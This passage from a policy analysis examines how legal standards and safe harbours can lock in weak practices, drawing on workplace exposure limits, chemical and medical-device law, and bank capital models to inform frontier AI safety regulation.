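On subjects the standard does cover, its effect depends on whether a company wants to add to it or depart from it. Suppose the standard prescribes a written test of what a model knows about biology, but a company prefers a trial that measures how much the model helps people in a laboratory. The company can run both and keep the presumption of conformity, at double the expense. If it drops the written test, it has to prove by other means that it complies with the Act. If that proof costs $3 million, a switch that would otherwise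 have gained the company $2 million loses it $1 million. The presumption rarely penalises a company for doing more than the standard requires, but it can discourage one from replacing a poor method with a good one.

The EU AI Act's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) allows the European Commission to write its own specifications under certain conditions, for example when it has requested a standard and no European standards body has accepted the request. This power helps more obviously when a standard is missing than when a weak one already exists.

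A safe harbour can do more to hold a practice in place, because it changes how much of the harm the company pays for. A developer that is liable for the full $8 million of harm in the example would spend $6 million to prevent it. If the legislature then excuses every company that follows the old standard, the developer no longer pays for the harm and has no financial reason to switch. If switching also means giving up the protection, adopting the safer practice would leave the developer worse off.

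American courts have generally not given companies this kind of protection on their own initiative. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, an article on defective products, explains that courts treat violating a safety regulation as negligence in itself, but treat compliance only as evidence in the company's favor. Critics of the liability system wanted compliance to count for more, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, rejected that change.

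The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety documentation, with a federal body certifying them. The proposed practices are more demanding than what most developers do, so this could well improve safety at first. But once a certificate protects a company from ruinous claims, the company has a strong reason to resist any revision of the standard that might make it lose the certificate. A legislature could reduce that risk by making the protection expire unless the company meets the latest version of the standard.

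### The T.J. Hooper and the limits of custom

Even without a statute, a common practice can gain legal weight through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A court has to decide what care was reasonable, and the trade's usual practice is an obvious guide. But if custom settled the matter, an industry could avoid liability if all its members were equally careless.

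An American appeals court faced this problem in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). The tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York in March 1928, each towing three coal barges. A gale off the New Jersey coast sank one barge from each tow. Radio bulletins had forecast stronger winds, and other tugs whose captains knew of the forecast had taken shelter. The crews' own radio sets aboard the *Hooper* and *Montrose* did not work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

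Whitney's course brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces much of the opinion, including the passage that made the case famous. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He said that courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them just because everyone else does. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so the court held the tugs liable.

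Hand's statement about a whole trade went further than the case required. Kierans and colleagues, who apply the decision to AI, describe going without a radio as common practice at the time, but Hand found "no custom at all" either way. Only one line of tugs supplied radios to its crews, and others left the matter to the crews. He reasoned that when some in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

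That narrower reasoning fits frontier AI quite well, since some developers' safety frameworks have good provisions that most others lack. If a developer without an internal audit function caused harm that an audit would have prevented, an injured person could point to other companies that had one. A claim that a developer should have done something no developer does, such as state how much catastrophic risk it will accept, would have to rely on Hand's broader statement.

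Later American law has kept to the principle. Under the Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook, following custom is evidence that a person was not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence". New Mexico judges can instruct juries that compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive", according to the instruction published on NMOneSource. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has a similar rule in negligence cases, according to Advocate Magazine's *The devil is in the details*. A developer there cannot count on winning such a case just by showing that it followed its competitors' practices.

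A company that knows of a better precaution takes a legal risk if it waits for the standard to catch up, which limits lock-in. It is less certain how much that risk matters in practice. People can sue for negligence only after they have suffered harm, and they have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented it. The owners of lost coal could show this with a weather forecast, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any company can pay, in which case the threat of a lawsuit will not make the company spend enough on prevention.

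Jurors and judges may also rely on custom more than the formal rule suggests. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that American courts rely so heavily on custom and conventional technology that the law in effect taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy what everyone does. A developer whose safeguard fails can find plenty of witnesses to say that most of the industry uses the same method. If it had instead used a newer method that is better on average, it would have to persuade a jury of that after the method had just failed.

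### How a written minimum can help reformers

The same legal rules can work in the other direction. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced swimming pool. If a private body's guidelines called for a fence, they count as custom, and a jury weighs them with the other evidence. If a statute required the fence, or a legislature had adopted a private standard that did, most American courts would treat the hotel as negligent without further argument about what was reasonable. But meeting the requirement is only evidence of care.

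A legal minimum that works this way puts strong pressure on companies below it and gives little protection to those that only just meet it. It also makes the companies below it easier to identify. The cargo owners in the tugboat case had to use witnesses to show which tugs carried working radios. If a rule had required radios, an inspector could have found the tugs without them before the storm.

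Whether a standard's benefits outweigh the harm of lock-in depends on what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, two have practices that each prevent $8 million of harm a year, and the other eight prevent $2 million each, for a total of $32 million. If a standard then requires everyone to reach $5 million and the two leaders keep their better practices, the total rises to $56 million. If both leaders drop to the minimum, it still rises to $50 million. But if the other eight would have caught up with the leaders within a few years, the total would have reached $80 million, and the harm from a standard that stopped this would grow every year it stayed in force. The leaders also tend to build the most capable models, so a decline in their practices could do more harm than this example shows.

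A standard also gives reformers a text to amend. Without one, someone who wants developers to test models before their own staff use them would have to persuade each company separately. With a standard, they can propose one new clause, and anyone who objects has to explain why the old wording is good enough.

There is some evidence that legislators improve on early texts. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how American states wrote laws for limited liability companies, a form of business that protects its owners from the firm's debts. Liebowitz and Margolis report that the states' laws became more alike, but that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. An important difference from AI safety is that companies can choose which state to register in, and states compete for their fees. The study still shows that legislators can copy one another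 without settling on the first state's version.

Anyone can propose an amendment, including companies that want weaker rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. The regulation's stated purpose was to simplify how the Act's rules are put into practice.

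## What happened when US workplace law adopted existing exposure limits?

The law can make a standard far harder to amend than it was to adopt. For example, in 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted about 400 limits on chemicals in workplace air from existing lists. By 2014 it had managed to update only a few.

### About 400 limits in one step

An exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may allow in the air its workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) gives an example with a limit of 100 parts per million (ppm). A worker spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50. The average is (2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8, or 81.25 ppm, so the employer has complied even though the worker breathed air at 150 ppm for a quarter of the shift.

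The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA two years in which it could adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards without public comment or a hearing. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports that the Labor Department already applied about 400 of the exposure limits the agency adopted to government contractors. The department had taken these from a list that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) published in 1968. About 25 others came from the American Standards Association.

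Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of specialists in workplace health hazards, though many of its members worked for government agencies. It calls its exposure limits "threshold limit values" and defines them as concentrations at which it believes "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed day after day without adverse effect".

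The shortcut helped workers in general industry, who had previously had no federal exposure limits and now had hundreds. A Senate report on the Act said it was essential that the standards be "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew, so Congress evidently saw the borrowed limits as a starting point.

### Did the limits record what factories already did?

Whether OSHA borrowed a health standard or codified industry practice depends on whether ACGIH's committee based its limits on medical evidence or on what factories were already achieving. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) tried to find out which by going back to the studies that ACGIH cited in support of its limits.

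In the 1976 edition of the supporting documentation, 225 of the 488 limits were based at least partly on experience with people. Roach and Rappaport found usable data on both exposure and harm for 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Of the people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered an adverse effect, and for irritants more than half had. In one chemical plant, 7 of 14 workers developed chloracne, a skin disease, from a mixture of PCBs at a tenth of the limit.

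If a limit marks the point where harm begins, people who breathe several times the limit should fall ill more often than people who breathe a fraction of it. Roach and Rappaport found practically no such relationship in the 1976 data, with an r² of 0.005 on a scale where 1 means that one quantity fully predicts the other. But the limits did tend to be higher where the cited studies reported higher exposures. The r² for that relationship was 0.26 in the 1976 data and 0.61 in the 1986 edition. They concluded that the limits mostly reflected levels that the committee thought industry could achieve or had already achieved.

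The correlation has other possible explanations. Companies and researchers probably keep people away from high concentrations of very poisonous substances, so the exposures and the limits would both be low for those substances even if the committee had thought only about health. Some of the people exposed were volunteers in test rooms rather than workers in factories. For the 1986 edition, Roach and Rappaport selected studies with exposures at or below the limit, which by itself tends to raise the correlation. The median group also had only about ten people.

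The committee's own chairman, Herbert Stokinger, provided more direct evidence. In a 1968 paper that Roach and Rappaport quote, he wrote that some limits, including those for lead, mercury and acetone, rested on "a decade or two of industrial experience". He considered this a strength because it produced "realistic" limits without large safety factors and so avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". OSHA later adopted the 1968 edition of the limits.

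This evidence makes it likely that many of the 1971 limits were after-the-fact standards, but it doesn't establish this for the whole list. More than half of the limits in the 1976 edition were not based on human experience, and Roach and Rappaport did not test those.

### Company scientists on the committee

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the limits in the 1986 documentation, just over a sixth of the list, and was the only basis for 15 of them. They could find written copies of far less than half of this information, and Stokinger told them that some of it had come by telephone.

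Two toxicologists from Dow Chemical took part in the committee's work as industry representatives from 1970, and an industrial hygienist from DuPont joined them in 1972. The committee gave them the main responsibility for documenting limits on their own employers' products. Hervey Elkins, a longtime member from the Massachusetts state government, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". If he was right, some of the limits protected workers less than copying the leading companies' existing practices would have.

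These appointments came too late to affect the 1968 list. Companies influenced the earlier limits mainly because they held most of the data. Government hygienists had little access to factories, and from the start the committee openly weighed health against cost to industry. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". Companies may therefore have influenced the limits that OSHA adopted in 1971 more by withholding data than by asking for particular limits.

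ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* (1988) objects to attaching regulatory requirements to the association's limits, as OSHA had done. The association intended them as guidelines for industrial hygienists. This is a reasonable complaint about the officials who turned the list into law, but it doesn't address the charge of company influence.

Individual members and supporters came closer to a reply. Stokinger maintained in 1988 that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm from exposures kept within the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the limit for benzene had been cut from 100 ppm to 10, and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5. Dennis Paustenbach pointed out in a 1990 editorial that more than 50 published papers described the committee's approach and that its members had invited criticism (quoted in Hamilton, 1996, *ACGIH*, a post to an online discussion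 group). This is a fair defence of the early members' motives, but outsiders can't check a limit when the evidence for it is in a company's private files or was never written down.

### The list changed and the law did not

ACGIH revises its list every year. *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) reports that by 1987 ACGIH had tightened 234 of its limits below OSHA's and added 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate. OSHA had meanwhile completed only 13 rules under its ordinary procedure, covering 26 substances. At that pace, it would have needed about 150 years to update the 234 outdated limits alone.

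A 1980 Supreme Court decision had made the ordinary procedure harder. OSHA had tried to lower its benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm because benzene causes leukemia and the evidence did not show any safe level. The Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm. It put the burden of proof on the agency and gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk. But 10 ppm was one of the limits OSHA had adopted in 1971, when nobody had to show that it was safe. OSHA eventually completed a new benzene rule.

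In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. It estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. OSHA again worked from ACGIH's list, and about 90% of the final limits were identical to those on it.

OSHA had another source available, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute that Congress created to advise it. Robinson and colleagues found that OSHA brought NIOSH in late and gave it six weeks to comment on the proposed limits. NIOSH later submitted more than 4,000 pages of testimony and documents, but the final rule largely matched the proposal.

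NIOSH considered OSHA's 1989 limits for 98 substances too weak and had already recommended its own numerical limits for 50 of them. For those 50, OSHA's limit exceeded NIOSH's by a median factor of 2.5 and a mean factor of 71.4. The median better reflects the typical gap, because two PCB mixtures and two groups of chromium compounds, with ratios of 500 or 1,000, make up more than four-fifths of the sum used to calculate the mean.

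Even the median doesn't describe the 1989 rule as a whole, because the comparison includes only substances whose limits NIOSH had objected to. NIOSH considered only health, whereas OSHA also had to consider whether industry could comply, and NIOSH called some of its own recommendations outdated. But OSHA wrote these limits when it was trying to modernise, and for most of the substances in the rule, the law before 1989 had set a weaker limit or none.

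### A court strikes down the whole update

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both challenged the rule. The industry groups argued that OSHA had covered too many substances on too little evidence, while the unions thought several limits were too weak. Together they disputed only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428.

*American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia) allows OSHA to regulate many substances in one rule but requires separate support for each limit. OSHA has to show that existing exposures to the substance pose a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that the affected industries could meet the limit with available technology and at a cost they could bear.

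The judges found many gaps in OSHA's justifications. OSHA had cited no studies for its limit on vegetable oil mist. To show that dry cleaners could afford a lower limit on perchloroethylene, a cleaning solvent, it had compared their costs with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, including barbers and funeral homes. Some limits were too lax by OSHA's own estimates. The agency expected 40 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the new limit for vinyl bromide, and said it had not set a lower one because it lacked time and resources.

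The judges accepted that a single rule might have been the only practical way to make a much-needed revision. But the power OSHA had used in 1971 had long since expired, and they held that only Congress could provide another shortcut. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought the court should have kept the limits that nobody had challenged and sent only the others back to OSHA.

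OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993 and went back to the old ones. In the notice that made this official, OSHA wrote that many of the old limits were out of date and "not sufficiently protective" of workers' health. It kept one new limit, on grain dust, because it had reached a settlement with the AFL-CIO and the grain industry.

In 1995 OSHA and NIOSH began a more modest attempt. They picked 60 substances, narrowed them to 20, and studied seven in detail. After several years OSHA decided not to write a rule for any of them. In 2014 OSHA reported that, with few exceptions, it had not updated its limits since 1971, although the US Chamber of Commerce and the country's professional associations of hygienists supported an update.

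### Court, statute or list?

The requirements for adopting a limit in 1971 were very different from those for changing it later:

| | Adopting a limit in 1971 | Changing it after the start-up period |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Not necessary | Necessary, with a hearing if anyone asks for one |
| Evidence of risk | No finding necessary | OSHA must show a significant risk at the current level and a reduction under the new limit |
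| Feasibility | No finding necessary | OSHA must show that industry can meet the limit, technically and financially |
| Many limits at once | Allowed | Allowed, but each limit needs its own support |

ACGIH tightened hundreds of its limits, while OSHA's rules still contained the numbers from 1968. Companies' influence on the committee may explain why some limits started out too high, or why ACGIH lowered them too little, but it can't explain why federal law kept the old limits after ACGIH had lowered its own.

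The 1992 ruling mainly determined which set of exposure limits stayed in force. If the court had followed Seminario's suggestion, about 400 of the limits in the 1989 rule would have survived, and many of those were real improvements. But OSHA would have faced the same requirements at the next update, and the 1989 limits would probably have gone out of date too.

Outdated limits survived mostly because of the statute, as the courts have interpreted it. At a House Committee on Education and the Workforce hearing, *Reaching a Consensus to Update OSHA's Permissible Exposure Levels* (2002), a lawyer for the Chamber of Commerce argued that Congress had meant the easy adoption of existing limits as a one-time exception and had wanted later rules on toxic substances to be harder to make. He added that OSHA won most of the court challenges to its rules. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence before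 a new limit forces thousands of employers to rebuild their ventilation, but the Act did not demand the same evidence for the limits already in force. Where the science was uncertain, the old limit stayed, even if little evidence had ever supported it.

OSHA and Congress also had choices. The agency might have defended more of its 1989 limits if it had involved NIOSH from the start and explained each one better. At the 2002 hearing, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both called the limits out of date. Twelve years later, OSHA still had "no new tools or increased resources" for controlling exposures.

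The legal limits meet all three conditions for lock-in. First, better limits were known and mostly feasible, since OSHA had based its 1989 findings on what industry was already achieving or could achieve with off-the-shelf equipment. Some of the states that run their own workplace safety programmes kept enforcing the 1989 limits after they no longer applied federally. Second, OSHA had shown which limits it would choose when it believed it was free to choose. Third, the old limits helped block the new ones, because OSHA could replace a limit only after proving that the exposures it allowed were dangerous.

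Employers' practices were less rigid than the federal limits. During the project that began in 1995, OSHA found that exposures to carbon disulfide and hydrazine had fallen substantially since 1989, and that some industries had voluntarily reduced exposures to safe levels. Dow and other large companies had their own internal limits. The outdated federal limits therefore mattered most to people whose employers did no more than the law required. If OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year had stayed correct from 1993 to 2014, losing the 1989 rule would have led to more than 14,000 deaths. The true number is probably lower, because some industries reduced exposures voluntarily and some states kept the stricter limits.

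Refusing to adopt the old list in 1971 might have been worse. If OSHA had needed to justify every limit, at the rate of 26 substances in its first two decades, most of the 400 would have had no federal limit in 1990. Congress could have let OSHA adopt the old list quickly and also given it a fast way to adopt later editions. OSHA could then have made the 234 stricter limits law soon after ACGIH published them, along with the limits that Dow and DuPont employees had drafted for their companies' products.

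## Did chemicals, medical devices and banking follow the same course?

OSHA's old exposure limits lasted largely because the agency had to prove each limit inadequate before replacing it. Old practices have also been hard to replace in other industries, for somewhat different reasons. American chemicals law exempted substances already on sale. Medical device law let manufacturers compare a new product with an older one instead of proving the new one safe. Banking regulators let large banks estimate their own risks, which is the closest parallel to AI companies writing their own safety thresholds.

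### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The EPA keeps an inventory of existing chemicals, which has grown to more than 70,000, and treats any chemical not on it as new. Companies must submit new chemicals for review, but the 1976 Act let existing ones stay on sale without review.

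Congress had a practical reason for this grandfathering. *EPA's Efforts to Identify and Control Harmful Chemicals in Use*, a 1984 report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, put the number of chemicals in use at nearly 60,000, with companies proposing about 1,000 new ones each year. Reviewing the old chemicals at 1,000 a year would have taken the EPA about 60 years. Taking them all off the market in the meantime would have shut down much of American industry.

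The Act did provide a way to deal with the most worrying chemicals. A committee would recommend chemicals for priority testing, and the EPA then had a year to start writing a rule requiring the tests or to explain why it would not. An early GAO report found that the EPA had not required tests on any of the 38 chemicals or groups of chemicals the committee had recommended by then. The EPA estimated that a final test rule would take about five years, and nine or more years could pass before it regulated a harmful chemical.

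New chemicals did not face much testing either. In 2005 GAO found that companies did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it to the EPA, unless the EPA had already issued a test rule. It also found that the EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" of identifying risks before a chemical went on sale. Grandfathering therefore only partly explains why so many chemicals were untested. If Congress had required the same review for every old chemical, the EPA would often have judged them without test results.

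### The failed asbestos ban

In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a mineral that causes cancer. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately, and the judges found that the EPA had not properly shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

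The court left part of the ban in force. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the agency could still prohibit asbestos in flooring felt, rollboard, certain kinds of paper, and any product that had not historically contained it. Manufacturers therefore could not introduce new uses of asbestos but could continue most of the old ones, even those that were just as dangerous.

Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA did not try to use this power to ban a chemical again after the ruling, and that people long regarded the Act as a dead letter. Eighteen years after the ruling, *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009) was still presenting Congress with options for strengthening the Act. Congress passed the Lautenberg Act in 2016, which LIMSWiki's *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976* describes as the first major overhaul in many years. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and required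 the EPA to work through existing chemicals in order of priority. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the agency banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form that American companies still imported. By the end of 2024 it had also issued final rules on a few solvents. The reform had restarted regulation of old chemicals, but the EPA had dealt with only a tiny part of its inventory.

Asbestos meets the test for lock-in reasonably well. The EPA had identified a stricter rule that it considered feasible. Its surviving ban on new uses is a rare example of what officials choose when no existing business stands in the way, and the Act, as the court read it, stopped them from making the same choice for old uses. The case is weaker for most of the inventory. Nobody found out whether those chemicals were harmful, so nobody can say that any particular one would have been replaced. For them,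 the better practice that the law kept out was testing.

### How an exemption can outlive its purpose

Exempting companies until their old equipment wears out can be reasonable, but the 1976 Act exempted the chemical rather than the factory. A company could therefore build a new plant in 1995 to make a chemical listed in the original inventory and still avoid the review that a new substitute would face.

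An exemption of this kind can hold back safer products. Suppose an old solvent and a safer new one cost the same to make, but the maker of the new one must spend $200,000 on its review and accept a 10% chance that the EPA will restrict it. Customers see no difference in performance, so they have little reason to pay more for the new one. The exemption therefore protects the old solvent from competition long after the original factory has worn out.

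AI developers replace their leading models much faster than chemical companies replace products. If a law exempted every model released before 2027, most of those models would matter little a few years later. Open models are an exception because nobody can recall the copies. Exempting a method would be more dangerous, for example by letting companies keep using any safety test they had adopted before a certain date. Like a chemical on the inventory, an old test could then remain acceptable, even for models its designers had not anticipated.

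### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Congress also extended federal control of medical devices in 1976. It intended the riskiest devices, known as class III, to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer submits evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices could use a quicker route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices of a type sold before 1976 could also use this route until the FDA required premarket approval for that type.

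In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg trace the claims of equivalence behind an artificial hip back through 95 different devices. The FDA had never assessed many older devices of this kind for safety and effectiveness, and they report that surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. The implant went on sale without clinical trials. Kim, writing for the University of California, reports that metal-on-metal hips often needed repair surgery at four or more times the rate of traditional ones.

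Each comparison in such a chain can be reasonable even though the last device has little in common with the first. If every new device shares 95% of the relevant features of the one before, the tenth device after the original may share only about 60% of the original's features (0.95¹⁰). Manufacturers could also claim equivalence to parts of different earlier devices. A new implant might combine the socket of one with the joint surface of another, even if nobody had tried the two together in a patient. If the original was never shown to be safe, even a perfect resemblance to it is little evidence that a new device is safe.

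In 1990 Congress directed the FDA to set a schedule for moving the remaining class III devices to full approval. RAPS, an association of people who work in regulatory affairs, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues on this directive and on the FDA's failure to finish the work by December 2012. The FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in 2016. By then DePuy had recalled the ASR, the best-known implant of this type.

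In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to establish that devices were safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process rather than amending it again. The FDA replied that the process should stay but that it was open to improving it. The committee added that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. Many of them had been used for years, which is some evidence of safety even if nobody ran a trial.

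Supporters of the 510(k) route have a good argument for ordinary devices. A clinical trial of a syringe that is slightly easier to grip would cost a lot and teach doctors almost nothing. A short trial might also have missed the problem with the hip implants, which can take years to fail. But neither argument explains why the highest-risk devices stayed on a route that Congress never meant them to use permanently.

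The evidence of lock-in is stronger for those devices than for most chemicals. Full approval was a known alternative, and manufacturers of other high-risk devices already had to obtain it. Congress had called for full approval of class III devices in 1976 and again in 1990. The old route stayed open because the law let the FDA delay the change, and every device the agency cleared in the meantime could serve as the comparison for another. The weak standard of evidence persisted even as the designs of the implants changed.

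### Comparing one AI model with the last

AI developers also have reasons to judge a new product by an old one. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests only after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. A model with three times the computing power of the last tested one could therefore have relied on its predecessor's results. If the next model tripled computing power again, the total increase would be ninefold, and the company would have to run new tests. This limit works only if the company measures from the last model it tested, rather than the last one it released. The 510(k) process had no such limit on how much a product could change over successive versions.

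The comparison with implants is partly unfair to AI companies, which do test many of their models, while some of the 95 ancestors may never have been properly tested. But AI is also the harder case. Training a larger model may produce abilities that nobody designed, and the predecessor's record is then a poor guide, whereas an engineer who changes the shape of a hip socket knows which part has changed. Developers also have less excuse for relying on comparisons, because they can run many tests on a new model within weeks instead of waiting years for a joint to wear out.

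### Why regulators let banks measure their own risk

A bank funds part of its lending with capital, mostly money from shareholders, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international minimum standards for how much capital banks need. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight, then require capital equal to a percentage of the total. If the requirement is 8%, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €4 million at 50%.

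Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, regulators set the risk weights themselves, placing every asset in one of five groups weighted from 0% to 100%. This system was crude and gave banks a reason to take more risk, because a loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one in the same group but earned more interest. Large banks meanwhile had their own computer models of risk. A 1996 amendment let them use these models to set capital for possible trading losses, and the second agreement, Basel II, extended this to ordinary lending.

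*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany, where Basel II took effect in 2007. A bank could keep the standard approach, with fixed risk weights for most corporate loans, or apply to use its own estimate of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted that estimate into a risk weight. To get a model approved, the bank had to show that it had already used it internally for at least three years. This part of Basel II was therefore literally an after-the-fact standard, because regulators accepted a practice only once a bank had established it.

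Bank supervisors examined each model before approving it and delayed approval if they were not satisfied. The bank then had to check the model every year and adjust it if its predictions did not match actual defaults.

### What happened to the German estimates

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors could not approve all their models at once, so for several years the same bank's capital requirements were based on its own estimates for some loans and on the standard approach for others. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to test whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimates affected their capital requirements.

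They looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of these banks at the same time. One bank might already be using its model to set the capital requirement for its loan, while another was still waiting for approval to do so. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default in the next year, but the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital the bank needed by 12.5% to 17.5%.

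The averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 point the same way:

| | Loans under the banks' own models | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The loans that the banks estimated to be safer defaulted slightly more often. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that someone in the bank knew the loans were risky. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates.

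The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, since it affected both kinds of loan and the gap appeared in every year of the study, including the recovery years. Banks also don't seem to have moved their worst models to the new system first. Supervisors approved the more developed models first, and these distinguished risky borrowers from safe ones more accurately but underestimated the overall level of risk.

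Banks also understated risk most for borrowers who already looked safe, where the shape of the formula means that a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. The gap between capital requirements and losses was also wider at banks that used the advanced version of the system, which let them estimate more of the inputs themselves.

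Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. A loan's estimated risk of default did not suddenly drop when the loan moved to the new system. But the estimates understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Their interpretation is close to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The evidence covers corporate loans in one country, though Behn and colleagues cite three other papers that support their findings in different settings.

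At the same banks, the estimates that did not affect capital were quite accurate, or slightly too cautious. Regulators saw models that worked well as internal tools, but the models became less accurate when capital requirements came to depend on them. This is a different problem from adopting a practice that was weak to begin with.

The largest banks gained from this. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard approach, partly because small banks could not afford the new system.

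### A limit on what the models can save

The Basel Committee found that the problem extended well beyond Germany. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a Centre for European Policy Studies paper, summarises a 2013 exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Against a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, 22 of the banks came within one percentage point, but the outliers were up to two points away. One bank could therefore look much safer than another partly because of how it built its models. A later study found that average risk weights on home loans ranged from 5% to 80%, although some of that variation reflected real differences between borrowers.

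Closer supervision helped, but not enough. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. The banks had to raise their risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, a 12% increase for the models under review. Arnal and Lannoo report that large unexplained differences remained after that.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models to lower its capital requirement, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In the Committee's example, the bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standard approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5 instead of 76. With an 8% requirement, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, compared with 11.2 under the standard approach alone.

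Regulators are phasing in the floor. In the EU it started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach the full 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the bank in the example is 77, which would barely affect it. Special treatment for some loans, including those to companies without a credit rating, lasts until the end of 2032, and the EU could extend it to 2036. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). In December 2025 Eurofi reported that the British floor would be fully in force by 2030.

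The EU may weaken its version before then. In July 2026 the European Commission argued in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) that the EU's adoption of international standards should take more account of European conditions. The Commission plans to propose changes to the floor and its temporary exceptions, according to Arthur Cox's *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector*. Legislation is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Berrigan (2026), a senior Commission official. Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the French proposal. Making the temporary exceptions permanent would cut banks' requirements the most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

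Banks argue that the floor fits poorly with their other requirements and treats low-risk loans too harshly. Arnal and Lannoo find no evidence that capital rules have held back lending in the euro area, and suspect that many banks mainly miss the savings they used to get from their models. The German results make that suspicion plausible, though they can't show that 72.5% is the right figure.

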